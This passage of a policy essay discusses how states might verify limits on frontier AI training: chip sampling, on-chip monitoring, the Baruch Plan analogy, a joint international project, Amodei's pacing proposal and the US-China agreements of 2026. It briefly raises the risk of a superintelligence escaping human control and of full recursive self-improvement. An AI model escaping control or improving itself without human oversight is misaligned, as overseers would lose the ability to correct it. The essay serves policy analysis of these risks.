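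The sample can stay this small no matter how many chips the country owns. But sampling can't detect a secret run at a site the inspectors didn't know about, so the method depends on an accurate count of chips leaving the factories.

The third group of methods, which includes part of Shavit's scheme, requires changes to the chips themselves. A chip could report its location or record how much work it had done. Millions of existing chips lack these features, and an owner with enough time and skill might disable them. Each side would also suspect that chips and monitoring devices designed by the other could be used for spying. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 chips it sold in China contained back doors.

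### What software progress hides

Better algorithms gradually make a dangerous project easier to conceal because it needs fewer chips. If training efficiency triples every year, the rate Scher and colleagues estimated, then the number of chips needed to train an ability that took 10²⁷ operations at the start falls by two-thirds each year. This assumes that the developer uses the same type of chip and that the run still lasts a hundred days.

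| Years later | Operations needed | Chips | Power for the servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁷ | 112,000 | 140 MW |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 12,400 | 16 MW |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 1,400 | 2 MW |
| 6 | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | 150 | 0.2 MW |

A project that satellites could easily find in the first year would fit in a large basement six years later, so a fixed limit is most useful for gaining a few years.

Changes in training methods also make training harder for inspectors to detect. Much recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts huge numbers of tasks and developers reward the successful attempts. During these attempts, the chips do almost the same work as when they answer customers' questions. A developer could also spread this work over several sites. Inspectors who saw only how hard the chips were running might not be able to tell whether they were being used to train a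 model or serve customers.

### How good verification has to be

Katzke and Futerman argue that imperfect checks would be enough, because in a trust dilemma a state needs only to be fairly confident that its rival is holding back. Suppose a government thinks its rival is as likely to cheat as to comply, and inspectors would catch a cheat 80 per cent of the time. If they find nothing, the chance that the rival is complying rises to

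0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.83.

In Katzke and Futerman's game, where mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side, a government that valued racing alone at 9.7 would hold back if it saw a probability of only about 0.77 that its rival would too. Even mediocre inspections could therefore keep two governments from racing if both slightly preferred mutual restraint.

These agreements would fail if either government valued racing alone at more than 10, because only a penalty could then stop it from cheating. Katzke and Futerman think that leaders who understood the danger would need little enforcement, since the prospect of war would deter them. That argument depends heavily on the same threat that makes MAIM doubtful. Inspections also have to work quickly. If a secret project takes nine months and inspectors need six to discover it and prove their case, the other side has three months left to respond.

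Their optimism also depends on being able to tell a superintelligence project apart from ordinary AI. They draw on a study by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, which finds that arms control works best for technologies whose military and civilian uses look different and that are not deeply embedded in a country's economy and armed forces. They concede that AI in general meets neither condition, but argue that a superintelligence project would meet both, because it would be separate from civilian AI and nobody would yet depend on it. This argument is less plausible now than it was in 2024. Amodei writes that since about the summer of 2026, companies across the industry, including his own, have been using AI to help build its successors. These companies also sell AI to the public, so inspectors might not be able to distinguish a superintelligence project from an ordinary AI business.

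### The "AI cartel"

Vaynman and Volpe are more pessimistic in a 2025 collection from RAND and Perry World House. They place AI in an arms control "dead zone", where military and civilian uses are so alike and so entangled that a monitor would need deep access to a state's military and commercial secrets. They therefore recommend making AI's military uses easier to recognise instead of trying to control AI itself.

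Under one proposal, a small "AI cartel" of leading states and companies would set common standards for military AI systems. These systems might carry watermarks that outsiders could check, run on separate hardware or follow special safety procedures. Companies would have commercial reasons to join, since governments might pay more for approved systems and help with the cost of compliance, while companies that refused could lose access to valuable markets. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which nuclear exporters formed after India's 1974 test, is an older example of suppliers agreeing on rules among themselves.

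Clearly marking data centres as military or civilian would ease the information problem. A state that saw its rival building a huge data centre could check whether it was for weapons or for customers, and might be less likely to assume the worst. But a government could cheat by secretly giving military work to a system marked as civilian. Keeping the two apart would be expensive, since the American military has been running Claude on Amazon's commercial cloud. Markings would also make military data centres easier to attack, though they would make it easier for an attacker to spare civilian ones.

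Critics can also object that companies might use the cartel to shut out competitors, and that China would not accept standards written in Washington. Making China a founding member would answer the second objection, but the members would then have to agree on which uses count as military. The plan seems better suited to autonomous weapons than to superintelligence, because a commercial system that could outthink every general would change the balance of power even if no one classed it as military.

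### The Baruch Plan

Governments faced many of these difficulties in 1946, when the United States offered to put atomic energy under international control. An official report that March, which drew heavily on the ideas of the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, had concluded that inspectors alone could not police national atomic industries, because power stations and bombs used the same materials. It proposed an international authority that would control uranium supplies and run the dangerous plants. The plants would be spread across many countries, so that no state could gain a decisive advantage by seizing those on its own soil.

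The financier Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version to the United Nations on 14 June. It guaranteed punishment for violators, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect them. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only after the control system was working.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Every state would first sign a ban on making, keeping or using atomic weapons, and destroy its stock within three months of the ban taking effect. Each would pass laws to punish its own violators. The states would work out international control later, and the veto would remain.

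The United States had only about nine bombs in mid-1946, but its leaders saw them as a counterweight to the Soviet army in Europe. If they destroyed the bombs and Moscow then refused inspection, they would have given up their advantage for nothing. Soviet leaders feared that, while the Americans still had their bombs, inspectors would discover how far behind the Soviet bomb project was and where Soviet industry was located. Soviet leaders also expected America's friends to have a majority on the new authority. Even if the Americans disarmed, their scientists would still know how to build a bomb, while Soviet scientists might never get the chance to learn.

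In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council could not adopt it without Soviet agreement. In 1947 the Soviet Union offered periodic inspections of declared plants. The Americans thought this inadequate because it would not reliably reveal secret plants. Random checks on declared chips have the same weakness.

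The talks might have failed even if the steps had been in a better order. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945 and might have refused any plan that stopped it. The United States tested two bombs at Bikini during the talks, and in August 1946 Congress restricted the sharing of atomic secrets even with Britain.

Rival builders may find an agreement easier to start if it asks for less at a time. Suppose that a completed agreement is worth 30 to a state, and that the state would lose 60 if it made its whole concession first and the other side then backed out. It would go first only if it saw more than a two-in-three chance that the other side would follow. If both sides split their concessions into ten equal steps and took turns, the state would lose at most 6 to a betrayal, so it would go first if it saw more than a one-in-six chance that the deal would be completed.

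Reversible steps are better still. A state can take back chips it has stored, but it cannot make a rival forget an algorithm or the location of a data centre. An AI agreement could therefore start with storing and counting chips at sites both sides already know about, and leave access to models and research until later.

### One project for everyone

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) describes a modern counterpart to the international authority proposed in 1946. Member states would build advanced AI together in one secure institution, forbid anyone else to build it and share the benefits. Looser versions, often compared to the European physics laboratory CERN, would let national projects continue.

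An exclusive project directly addresses the commitment problem, because no member would pull ahead of the others. A project that allowed national competitors would do much less. Its scientists could take what they learned from one another back to a secret laboratory at home. The country hosting the project could also seize it when success was near. The members could reduce that danger by dividing the computers among several countries and requiring keys from each of them to run the finished model. The 1946 report proposed spreading atomic plants around the world for much the same reason.

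Critics worry more about what would happen if the project succeeded. Whoever controlled it would have no rival to restrain them, and if the AI escaped human control, nobody else would have a comparable system to help contain it. The members would also have to agree on what to do with a superintelligence, which is harder than agreeing on how to build one. If China and the United States could not settle that in advance, each would have reason to prepare for a fight over the project.

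### Promises to share the gains

Rival builders could develop the technology separately and promise to share the results. Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) suggests that the United States and its allies offer some of AI's benefits to countries that regulate it well and help keep the technology from spreading to others. China has also called for wider sharing. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation and warned that AI could become "an exclusive game" for a few countries and companies.

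A promise to share money is easy to break, however, and a state with a decisive strategic advantage could break it safely. Sharing power would be more dependable. In the earlier example of two states dividing 100 now and 200 later, with war costing each of them 10, the falling state attacked because it expected 140 from war and at most 130 from peace. If its rival gave it enough chips and models to keep its chance of winning a later war at 0.15 instead of 0.1, the most that it could count on from peace would be

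100 + 0.15 × 200 + 10 = 140.

The other state would prefer peace if its chance were slightly above 0.15. The rising state would still be far stronger, so in this example it could avoid a war without giving up most of its lead.

The recipient might use the chips to catch up or to build weapons. This risk cannot be removed entirely, because the gift works by making the recipient harder to coerce. The chips could at first be kept in a neutral country, under inspection. The recipient would have less reason to fear being cut off if moving them across its border took only days.

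Benefits also have to reach people who might otherwise oppose the deal. A government that gave away valuable computers while its own workers were losing their jobs could expect the next government to cancel the deal. A treaty with fixed deliveries would make cancelling harder, though not impossible.

### Amodei's plan to slow down

The most prominent proposal of 2026 for slowing the race came from Amodei, one of the people leading it. His September essay asks companies to take enough time to make each model safe, rather than to halt, and to have outside evaluators confirm that they have done so. After accepting embedded evaluators, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with legal help from their governments. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. He thinks even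 an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

In November he called for American legislation that would include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", in which AI improves itself without human help. Such a law could also reassure other countries. Beijing could read it, watch for prosecutions and compare it with what its own agencies saw. It would learn more that way than from a chief executive's private promise.

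The idea had support inside the industry. Fortune (2026) reported in July that staff from several AI companies had asked Washington to back an international effort to build the tools needed to "pace" development. They did not yet ask any company to slow down. An account from Fudan University in Shanghai describes an earlier Anthropic proposal for the leading laboratories to slow or pause training together, and stresses that the proposal had strict limits.

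Amodei wants to keep export controls while negotiating with China, and says that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice America's lead. His plan is therefore less generous to China than Leavy (2026) suggests in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Chinese leaders could find it as hard to accept as Soviet leaders found Baruch's terms, because the leading state would keep its advantage while the other submitted to checks. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react if America gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants.

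Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, instead questions whether the industry should police itself at all. He points out that Anthropic was leading the race when its chief executive, Amodei, proposed to slow it. An agreement among companies could protect the firms already in front, so the case for Amodei's plan is much stronger if public authorities set the limits and choose the evaluators.

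### What governments agreed in 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May and opened a channel for talks between their governments. The first AI dialogue took place in September as part of the two countries' trade consultations, according to a Chinese Commerce Ministry spokesman quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Before the dialogue, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, did not expect a treaty but urged both sides to discuss the risk of losing control of AI and begin talking about how to slow its development.

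Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September strengthened the talks. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a communication channel for AI incidents and a China-US AI Dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with another meeting due in November. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

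ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the American and Chinese texts, which are almost identical except that the American one says "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese one says "AI". China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, added that the leaders had agreed to jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Neither text limits what either country may build or gives anyone a right to inspect.

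The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports US treasury secretary Scott Bessent's statement that they had agreed no major military operation should start without human involvement. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is vaguer. It quotes no military agreement, only Xi's call for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control. If the promise is as broad as Bessent described, it goes further than the 2024 statement by Xi and President Biden, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. But no outsider can check whether an officer considered an AI's advice or approved it automatically.

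Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned at the same meeting that regulation could hold back innovation. His position leaves room for hotlines or narrow military rules, but little for limits on training. Three days earlier, his administration had tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the leaders did not resolve their dispute over chips. Bessent said that China was ordering few of the H200 chips it could still buy because it was trying to build its own. If China succeeds, American controls will affect it less, and inspectors will also have to count chips from Chinese factories.

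Other governments have tried to bring more countries into agreements on AI. On 9 November, six governments, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. On 23 November, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to create a global framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). His term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to take up the appeal.

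| Event | What it commits anyone to |
|---|---|
| Beijing summit, May | The United States and China will talk about AI |
| Xi's visit to Washington, September | They will exchange views on AI, set up an incident channel and conclude a military crisis memorandum |
| Paris Call, November | Signatories support outside testing "where appropriate" and alerts about serious incidents, with no deadlines or common risk limits |
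| Shenzhen meeting, November | By the American account, humans will take part in any major military decision |
| UN Secretary-General's appeal, November | Nothing |

Almost all of this concerns communication, which can prevent a war that starts by mistake. None of it would reassure a government that expected its rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They could publish the Shenzhen promise in words that both governments accept, which would show whether they had agreed to the same thing. They could also have their officials rehearse the incident channel before either side needs it.
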